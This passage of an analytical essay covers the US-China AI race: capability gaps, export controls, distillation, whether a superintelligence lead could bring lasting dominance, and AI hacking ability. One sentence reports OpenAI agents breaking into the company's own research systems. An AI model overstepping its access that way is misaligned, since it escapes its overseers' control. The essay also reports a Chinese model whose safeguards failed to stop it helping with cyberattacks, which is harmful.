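| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average |

Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. The best of them are Chinese, so the last row also roughly indicates where China stands.

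CAISI's method is the best documented. It gives each model an ability θ and each test question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then compared the American and Chinese trends.

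The size of the measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which aren't public, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 97 percent against 100 percent. But on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78 percent.

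When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, many people concluded that China had caught up with the US. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to tests of front-end coding in which K3 beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But K3 did worse than the best American models in a government test of hacking, described in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The assessment doesn't convert this gap into months, but Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations'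 *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), interprets it as a lag of about six months in hacking, and puts China six to eight months behind overall.

Some analysts measure the gap in percent, which is harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models' shortfall had narrowed to 6 percent in June, from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. These percentages shrink when a test gets too easy, because every good model then scores near the maximum. They are a poor measure of how long the follower needs to catch up.

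The gap appears to have widened again since. In early December, the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index was MiniMax-M4, with 47 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Huxiu notes that the gap was only 4 points in January, but the two gaps are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis has since changed its test to give more weight to unpublished questions and long, complicated tasks. The recent trend is more informative. In a little over a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

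All these comparisons cover models that people outside the companies that made them can use. If American developers keep stronger models to themselves for longer than Chinese developers do, the real lead is larger.

### Turning a compute gap into months

A simple model shows roughly how long a delay to expect from a given shortage. Suppose a leader has just trained a model with an amount of compute C, and a follower has only C/g, so g is the compute gap. Each year, better methods reduce the compute needed for the same ability k-fold, while the follower's compute grows m-fold. After t years the follower needs C/kᵗ and has (C/g) × mᵗ. It catches up with the leader's original model when these are equal, which means (km)ᵗ = g, or

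t = ln g / (ln k + ln m)

If g = 10, k = 3 and m = 4, then t = 2.30 / (1.10 + 1.39) = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. The leader will have moved ahead by then, but the follower will be where the leader was 11 months earlier. Evaluators try to measure this lag.

These inputs are illustrative. The tenfold gap is loosely based on Epoch AI's comparison of company spending, and the other two are round numbers. Other inputs give quite different delays:

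| Compute gap (g) | Yearly gain in efficiency (k) | Yearly growth of follower's compute (m) | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| 36 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 7 |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the gap, so large changes in the gap change the delay only modestly. At k = 3 and m = 4, halving China's compute adds a little over three months, whatever the gap was before. If smuggled chips are a third of China's compute, stopping all smuggling from the start would have added about two months.

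Slowing the growth of China's compute has a larger effect. If its compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling, the delay grows from 11 months to 15. If its compute stops growing, the delay is more than two years. So a one-time sale of chips matters less than a continuing supply.

The measured lag of seven or eight months is shorter than the 11 months in the example. At the same k and m, a lag of eight months means that Chinese developers perform as if they had about a fifth of the Americans' compute, but companies such as Z.ai and MiniMax seem to have less than a tenth. I would not read much into the exact difference, because nobody knows k or m well. But a 36-fold compute gap, the estimate for OpenAI and DeepSeek, would imply a lag of 17 months, and no evaluator in the table found an average close to that.

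The formula also assumes that new methods reach both sides at the same time. But American developers keep many of their methods secret and have more compute for the experiments that lead to new ones, so the true delay should be longer than the formula predicts. This makes the short measured lag more surprising.

### How a follower catches up with fewer chips

One explanation is that Chinese developers use their compute more efficiently. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that after the 2022 controls Chinese researchers shifted their attention towards subjects such as compressing models and running them efficiently. The timing fits but doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5,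 though the figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 5 points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

But efficiency helps a follower catch up only if the follower is *more* efficient than the leader. Methods that everyone uses are already part of k. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in late 2025 that neither DeepSeek's models nor Kimi K2 was strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in efficiency. More recent prices support this view. Although DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 now costs $5.08 per task, according to Huxiu, while OpenAI's much better GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01. But the cost of running a model is only indirect evidence of how efficiently its developer trained it, and Chinese developers may also be paying more for scarce chips.

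Distillation probably explains more. It can take millions of questions to a rival's model, but it saves much of the expensive work of finding out what good answers look like. The White House says Moonshot used this method for K3, and McGuire notes that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. K3 could also have picked this up from the large amount of Claude's writing now on the internet, but Z.ai's problems also suggest that distillation matters. One of the people who spoke to The Business Times said that GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had got better at preventing it.

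Distillation has limits. McGuire says it replaces only part of the training process, and the rest still requires chips. In *America First*, mtslive thinks that K3 definitely borrowed from American models but that this can't explain all its abilities. mtslive adds that American labs have adopted several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered. A developer that relies on copying also can't get ahead of the model it copies.

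This last point affects how to interpret the measured lag. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and ones derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and so on. If many of them are derived, China could be eight months behind as long as America keeps releasing better models, but much further behind if it had to work alone. Protecting models from distillation could then widen the lead without any change in chip exports.

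Open models also help Chinese companies, because when one company publishes its weights, its competitors can build on them instead of repeating the training. Jin and colleagues found that, within each size class, the best versions adapted by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the original releases. They also found that Chinese developers copied AI software projects to work on much more often around major American policy announcements, and that the increase was about twelve times the increase among American developers. Publishing the weights may also save Chinese companies chips, since foreign customers can run the model on their own hardware.

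Releasing models openly only partly gets around the chip shortage. K3 is free to download, but it is so large that users need advanced AI chips to run it, and almost all of those are American. Open models also can't give Chinese companies an advantage over American companies, which can download them just as easily.

China could also put its scarce chips in one place. CSIS considers this the most important possibility, because a country needs only one laboratory at the frontier. Harithas thinks China already has enough chips to match the 100,000-chip clusters of early 2025, and could perhaps build clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. Under the formula, a laboratory that narrowed its compute gap from tenfold to twofold would cut its delay from 11 months to just over three.

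I doubt that this explains the current lag. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and several large internet companies all compete for chips, and Moonshot's dependence on data centres abroad would be odd if the state were already giving its best developers all they needed. Concentrating chips would also mean taking them from companies that use them to serve customers, and the government would have to guess which laboratory deserved them. CSIS expects the strategy to fail eventually, once a single frontier model requires millions of chips. But Beijing could still try it if it decides that the race is nearly over.

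### How much of the delay comes from the controls

Even if we knew exactly how much the chip shortage slows China, we would not know how much the export controls slow it, because lack of money also limits how many chips some companies buy. Anthropic outspends MiniMax and Z.ai partly because investors gave it far more money, and those two companies would still be small if they could buy any chip they liked. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, however, can afford many more chips than they can get.

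Suppose the gap would have been fivefold without controls and is tenfold with them. In the illustrative formula, the controls account for about three of the 11 months. If the gap would have been only twofold, they account for almost eight. I don't know of a good estimate of how large the gap would have been without controls, and this matters more to the value of the controls than the exact number of chips in China.

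Chinese models got closer to American ones while the controls got tighter, but this doesn't settle whether withholding chips widens the lead. For most of that time China could still buy Nvidia's weakened chips, smuggling and remote access were easy, and distillation got more useful as American models improved. Supporters of the controls, such as Feith, point to the effort smugglers make and to Chinese AI leaders, who have repeatedly named chips as their main constraint. This is good evidence that the controls hurt, but not enough to show whether they set China back one month or ten.

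The wider gap this autumn does not vindicate the controls either. The remote-access rule came too late to affect models released in November. Better defences against distillation may partly explain the gap, as may the growing use of AI to do AI research, which Huxiu also mentions. Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1 percent earlier in the year. If this is driving American progress, compute could matter more than it used to, because the company with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six, and expects smuggling, renting and distillation all to get harder at once. The next year should therefore test the controls better than the last four did.

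### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

The most serious objection to the controls is that they help Huawei. When Nvidia could sell freely in China, few Chinese companies had good reason to buy a worse product. Since then, Huawei has gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. They bring in money, and their engineers help make Huawei's chips usable. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research that found American restrictions appeared to have spurred domestic substitution. Parekh reports that the New York Times recently described Huawei as central to China's AI effort.

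Feith replies that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls. China came to dominate or make its own high-speed trains, solar panels, batteries and drones, although the United States never placed comparable restrictions on those industries. Feith argues that selling China chips would therefore not make it give up on producing its own, and would even subsidise the effort.

The examples show that Beijing doesn't need American export controls as a reason to build an industry, but controls may still affect how fast it builds one. China's government already wanted domestic AI chips in 2020, yet Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's. They changed their behaviour largely because they could no longer get Nvidia's best chips.

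However, Huawei's main problem today is a shortage of factories rather than customers. Chinese AI companies are desperate for compute and would presumably buy most of what it could make. If so, banning or allowing Nvidia's chips has little effect on Huawei's production this year. The controls on chipmaking equipment affect that production more. Since 2019 they have kept China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has produced fairly advanced chips with older machines by printing each layer in several steps. But Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which came out in 2026, is still slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

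The equipment controls also have gaps. Feith says China still buys enormous amounts of machinery from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American companies that ship from other countries. He also warned in June that Chinese companies might be able to order advanced chips from factories such as Taiwan's TSMC. The November rule seems to address part of this because, according to Morrison Foerster, it gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an unapproved customer's design falls outside the controls.

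China might also find another way to make advanced chips. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly has a prototype EUV machine and was aiming to use it for mass production in 2027. Harithas also mentions less conventional options, such as chips that imitate the brain or use materials other than silicon. Most such projects will probably fail, but the controls give China a much stronger reason to fund them.

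Beijing's policy weakens the case for selling chips to China to hold Huawei back. If Chinese officials limit purchases of Nvidia's H200 to protect domestic chipmakers, as the Financial Times reported, allowing the sales wouldn't take many customers from Huawei. That case would have been stronger in 2022, when Chinese companies were still free to choose their chips and preferred Nvidia's.

### A lead now and a lead later

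Both sides of this argument could be right about different years. Chip controls reduce China's compute immediately, and any boost to its chip industry comes later. Suppose the controls halve China's compute today but make it grow 19 percent a year faster than it otherwise would. After four years, China would have about as much compute as it would have had without the controls, since 1.19⁴ is about 2, and from then on it would have more.

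That may be too pessimistic, because Huawei is starting from so little. Suppose American production grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of computing power sold worldwide, and Huawei starts at 2 percent of American production. Huawei's output would then have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to catch up in five years, or 3.7-fold a year to catch up in ten. China can benefit without catching up, and exponential growth in chip production may slow for everyone. But it would be surprising if China's industry outproduced America's before the early 2030s, particularly if the equipment controls hold.

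So the controls probably add some months to the American lead for the next few years, but they risk shrinking or eliminating it in the 2030s. That should be clearly worthwhile to someone who expects AI to reach a decisive point by 2028, but it could easily be a bad trade to someone who expects the contest to go on for decades, like the ones over cars or telecommunications.

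## Whether the first to superintelligence would gain lasting dominance

If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate every other country permanently, even a small chance of changing which country got there first would outweigh everything Nvidia could earn in China. The argument for lasting dominance depends on a series of steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones. AI has clearly begun to speed up AI research, but it is much less clear that a country with superintelligence could disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

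### How six months could become five years

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because the dominant power may have to be safe from every present and future attack. The United States and Russia, for example, can destroy each other's cities, but neither dominates the other.

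According to The Cairo Review, Bostrom was not thinking of a contest between great powers. Aschenbrenner described such a contest in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which has a chapter called "The free world must prevail". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that chapter as an example of the view that whoever gets to superintelligence first could take over the world. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, depicts such a race between fictional versions of OpenAI and DeepSeek.

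The argument for lasting dominance starts with AI taking over AI research. A developer could then run many thousands of AI researchers, which would build better AI researchers, so progress would speed up. The leader would reach this stage first. Even if its rival stayed the same number of months behind, the gap in ability would grow because each month would contain more progress. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons and become strong enough to dictate terms before the rival caught up.

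The gap in ability is simply the lead in time multiplied by the speed of progress. The table measures it in progress at the earlier pace:

| Lead | Gap at the earlier pace | Gap at twice the pace | Gap at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| 8 months | 8 months | 1 year 4 months | 6 years 8 months |

Five years is a long time in AI. ChatGPT came out only four years ago.

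The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, but many experts take something like it seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

The assumption that the gap in time stays the same gets less attention, and it depends on secrecy. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute but learns every new method immediately. However fast the methods improve, its models will always be as good as the leader's would be with a tenth of the compute, so the leader doesn't pull away, and faster progress shortens the delay. If ten years of efficiency gains happened in one year (k = 3¹⁰ instead of 3), the 11-month delay in the earlier catch-up example would fall to about two months.

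The follower stays the same amount of time behind the leader only if it has to rediscover the leader's methods and goes through the same acceleration later. The gap could grow if the leader's AI researchers keep finding things that the follower's can't. So an AI developer that wants to turn a small lead into a large one has to keep its methods secret.

### How much AI research AI already does

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. The company wants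 an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The agents' performance is still uneven. According to OpenAI's figures from November, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference.

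Anthropic's measurements are similar. Claude takes part in about 90 percent of the company's research and development and leads about a quarter of it, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). It is also getting better at deciding what to do next, which is harder to automate than writing code. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

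But research is not yet close to ten times faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The amount of code produced is a poor guide to research speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers were already producing eight times as much code as they had between 2021 and 2025. The same report says the company has not reached recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

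A simple calculation shows why heavy use of AI can have a modest effect. Suppose AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI doubles the speed of 90 percent of the work, research goes 1.8 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's estimate. If AI did that 90 percent instantly, research would go only ten times as fast. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over nearly all of the work, including choosing which ideas to pursue. OpenAI says its people still make those choices, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

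Even complete automation might not lead to runaway progress, because new ideas may get harder to find. Suppose that automated researchers take a year to double their own ability, that each doubling doubles the speed of research, and that each doubling takes d times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes d/2 times as long as the one before, but nobody has a reliable value for d. If d is 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then about 7, and infinitely many of them would fit into four years. In reality something would stop this, but perhaps not soon enough to reassure the country in second place. If d is 3, the doublings take 12 months, then 18, then 27, so progress slows down.

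Experiments also need compute, and better ideas can only partly replace it. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, work on other models soon used about 85 percent of the chips this freed for one type of training. Researchers evidently already had other uses for those chips.

This shortage of compute is a reason to doubt that AI progress will explode, and it makes dominance by either country less likely. But it isn't a good reason to dismiss chip controls. If experiments are the bottleneck, the country with more chips can run more of them, so chips matter more to which country, if either, becomes dominant.

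### Stolen models

A developer could lose much of its lead in one successful theft. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American model. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* recommends assuming that China is competent, has advanced espionage capabilities, and will follow American AI development closely. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to stay ahead for long. His main evidence is that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months.

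Those figures have the usual problems of percentage gaps, and they also come from a period when American companies released most of their good models. A company that believed it was about to gain a large lead might keep its best model to itself, which would also prevent others from distilling it.

Stealing the leader's model would help a follower less than it may seem, because the copy would soon be out of date if progress were fast, and the follower would need chips to run it. At ten times the earlier pace, a month-old copy would be as far behind as a ten-month-old model used to be. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, according to Huamani. A thief with a tenth of the compute could run only about 3,000 of the same agents. Chip controls would therefore still have some value after a theft, but probably not enough to make up for poor security at the American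 company.

### Designing weapons and building them

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by the RAND think tank, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even an enormous lead in AI would bring dominance. He argues that if AI came up with a brilliant way to make drone swarms work, people would still have to build the factories, organise production and teach the armed forces to use the drones. This would take thousands of decisions by people with different interests and knowledge, and cleverness can't replace all the information they hold.

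In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and manufacturers would still have to make the products. If he is right, there may be no moment when one country is suddenly ahead in everything.

These delays are a serious problem for the dominance argument. If a rival stays six months behind and factories keep working at their usual speed, the leader will have designs for weapons that are five years better but only six months to build them before the rival has the same designs. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it still did not stop the Soviet Union from getting them. Dan Wang uses this comparison to question whether America could keep superintelligence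 to itself. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute replies that getting the bomb first mattered a great deal during the Second World War and much less in the Cold War. On this view, the value of being first depends partly on whether the countries are already fighting for survival.

Superintelligence could also speed up manufacturing by designing better robots, which would build more factories and more robots. This supports the case for lasting dominance, but today's factories would have to make the first of those robots, and China installs far more industrial robots than the United States does. Even with better models, the United States might struggle to turn its lead into a military one if China still led in manufacturing.

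Cyberattacks largely avoid the factory problem. IAPS suggests that a country with a large enough lead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development and then build up economic, industrial and military superiority. This is probably the most plausible way to make a lead last, because it lengthens the lead and gives the leader's factories more time to produce. The leader's AI would have to keep breaking into Chinese data centres after China knew about the attempts.

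### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two kinds of military superiority that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition, because under subnuclear dominance a rival could still destroy the leader's cities and so could refuse to obey.

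Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a first strike is suicidal as long as the victim can retaliate. The size of the victim's arsenal matters much less than whether enough of it survives the attack.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how well nuclear weapons protect a country. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Despite its superiority in wealth, soldiers and warheads, America hasn't even persuaded North Korea to stop developing them. If AI made America several times richer, it still couldn't conquer North Korea, let alone China.

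To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that destroys nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and hide weapons abroad. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, China could put some in Qinghai Lake.

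A first strike must be extremely reliable against each weapon to have a good chance of destroying them all. If an attacker has to destroy 300 weapons and has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If the chance for each weapon rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying all 300 rises to 74 percent. AI might conceivably achieve that improvement, but the attacker would have to know that it had, and it could not rehearse the strike against the real target.

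Confidence is crucial, as a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes clear. Let V be the value of a successful first strike, D the damage if it fails, I the cost of attacking and π the probability of success. Attacking is worthwhile only if V is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize has to be worth more than 102 if an attack has a 50 percent chance of success, but only about 2 if it has a 99 percent chance. A leader who trusted an AI's prediction of 99 percent could therefore find an attack attractive. The paper treats the AI race as worse than a nuclear standoff because it assumes that the first country to reach AGI dominates absolutely and has no second strike to fear, an assumption Fearon disputes.

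Missile defence has similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can overwhelm the defender. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb that was smuggled in. Fearon notes that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a desperate government could use the same routes for small nuclear devices.

The best reply to Fearon is that a country might not have time to build the countermeasures he describes. Nuclear powers have kept their deterrents partly because military technology improved slowly enough for them to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the hypothetical example of the United States acquiring a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been strongly tempted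 to strike first. Automated military research could create such a mismatch today. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, suggests that it could give a country systems for tracking submarines and mobile launchers, along with more precise missiles to hit them.

But the attacker would also have to build vast numbers of sensors and weapons, and its rival could see some of the preparations and start hiding warheads. Five years of progress at the ordinary pace doesn't look like nearly enough, because no five-year period since the 1960s has let one major nuclear power disarm another. At a hundred times that pace, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress, and past experience would be a much poorer guide.

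Some people think it is hopeless to try to set limits on what superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash the people who control the weapons. But he argues that if superintelligence could do anything, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. That is a good answer to people who justify the race by claiming that AI's powers will be unlimited, but it doesn't show that those powers will be limited.

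Fearon's conclusion is convincing for a lead of months and moderately faster progress, but less convincing as the lead or the speed-up grows. Even then, a country would gain dominance only if it were willing to risk losing its own cities by relying on weapons it had never used.

### Sabotaging the leader

A country that feared domination could try to stop its rival before the rival built superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that if one country makes a bid for a strategic monopoly, others will sabotage its project by secretly degrading training runs or, if necessary, attacking data centres. Since each country expects this, none should dare to make the bid. MAIM is both a prediction about how governments will behave and a proposal for keeping the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine it with continued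 competition and efforts to keep advanced chips from spreading uncontrollably.

Mazarr thinks the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack either, since progress towards superintelligence has no obvious threshold. A developer that moved fast enough might also be able to block an attack by the time it came. He also expects the doctrine to make both governments dangerously nervous about what they can't see.

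Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computer research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The people who most expect the first to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance should therefore also expect rivals to try hardest to sabotage it. Someone who agrees with Fearon has less reason to fear such dominance or sabotage.

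Mazarr's objections are stronger against bombing than against quiet interference. A saboteur only has to delay the leader long enough to catch up, not destroy every data centre. This summer OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its own agents had broken into its research systems. If progress were ten times faster than before, a two-week stop would lose nearly five months of progress at the earlier pace. A foreign intelligence service might be able to cause a similar pause, especially with AI to help it. But OpenAI also moved some of its work elsewhere, and a developer that expected sabotage would spread out its chips and tighten its security. MAIM might shorten a lead, but relying on it to prevent one would be reckless.

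### When chips would decide who dominates

For chip exports to determine who dominates the world, all of these would have to be true:

1. Superintelligence arrives while export controls still limit China's compute, probably before the mid-2030s.
2. Automated research makes progress many times faster, and the speed-up lasts.
3. The leader keeps its models and methods secret and survives attempts at sabotage.
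4. The leader can overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival catches up.
5. The leader's government controls its AI and is willing to use the advantage.
6. The chips in question make the difference between a sufficient lead and an insufficient one.

If each of the six conditions had an even chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of meeting all six would be 1 in 64. But they are connected. AI that improves fast enough to meet the second condition also makes the fourth more likely, though it is probably also harder to control. Even a few percent chance of permanent power would matter enormously, so doubts about individual conditions aren't enough to dismiss the argument.

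People on both sides tend to overlook the sixth condition. The United States is already ahead, so export controls mostly affect the length of its lead. Suppose the lead would be five months without controls and eight months with them. If turning superintelligence into dominance takes two months, the United States would achieve it either way, and if it takes three years, no country would. The controls change the outcome only if the time needed is between five and eight months, or if selling chips would let China reach superintelligence first.

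Americans who mainly fear *Chinese* dominance have another option. If Fearon is right, keeping American submarines hidden and command systems secure would protect the United States even if China won the race.

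## What a lead of months is worth in cyberattack, defence and war

A lead can be useful even if it never brings dominance. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where American models reached a dangerous level of ability roughly six months before any known Chinese model, and defenders used the time to repair software. Big companies repaired a great deal, but volunteer programmers repaired much less. The case is weaker for war, because many military uses of AI need few chips and depend more on the armed forces involved than on having the newest model.

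### The Mythos head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. Hackers can use such flaws to break into computers until the software's makers publish a fix, called a patch, and users install it. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software, so that they could patch their flaws first.

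A few days later, in *Jensen Huang*, an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used Mythos to argue against selling chips to China, though he said he was playing devil's advocate and hadn't made up his mind. He argued that American developers have more compute, so they reach such abilities first and can hold a model back while American companies patch their software. If Chinese developers had enough chips to get there at the same time, he said, their government's hackers could search the same software for flaws before anyone had fixed them.

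The US government soon took a similar view of the model itself. In June it used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). The order protects the head start but can also shut out some defenders, since programmers around the world maintain the software that American companies use.

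### How long it lasted

Claims that China had caught up began within three months. In June, researchers said that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios (*Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity*, 2026). The same month, the Chinese security company 360 presented what it called China's version of Mythos (Fadilpašić, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*, 2026).

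But after finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write a program that exploits it and then move from one computer to the next. Chinese models were further behind at these steps. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and about as good at long ones as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Both Claude models came out before Mythos.

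The British and American government test of Kimi K3 in July also measured how well models could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the best American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

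Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, went only to trusted partners at first, much as Mythos had (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026)). By October the security firm Irregular had found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, though behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

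The first Chinese model to match Mythos on these harder tasks was probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October and made free to download in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, the version Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks. On one of them, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin. That is too few attempts to show that the Chinese model is better. No one was defending any of the networks.

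Chinese developers therefore took about four months to match the June model. They probably needed no more than six months to match Mythos Preview, assuming it was no better than its successor. After seven months, anyone could download a model of this kind. Chinese government hackers may have had a capable model earlier, but there is no public evidence of it.

Several months is a long time in this field. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months lets the leader's models handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rival's models can. The leading models also keep improving. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since broken into a simulated network that both K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed to break into, so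 defenders with access to them have a new head start.

### What defenders did with the time

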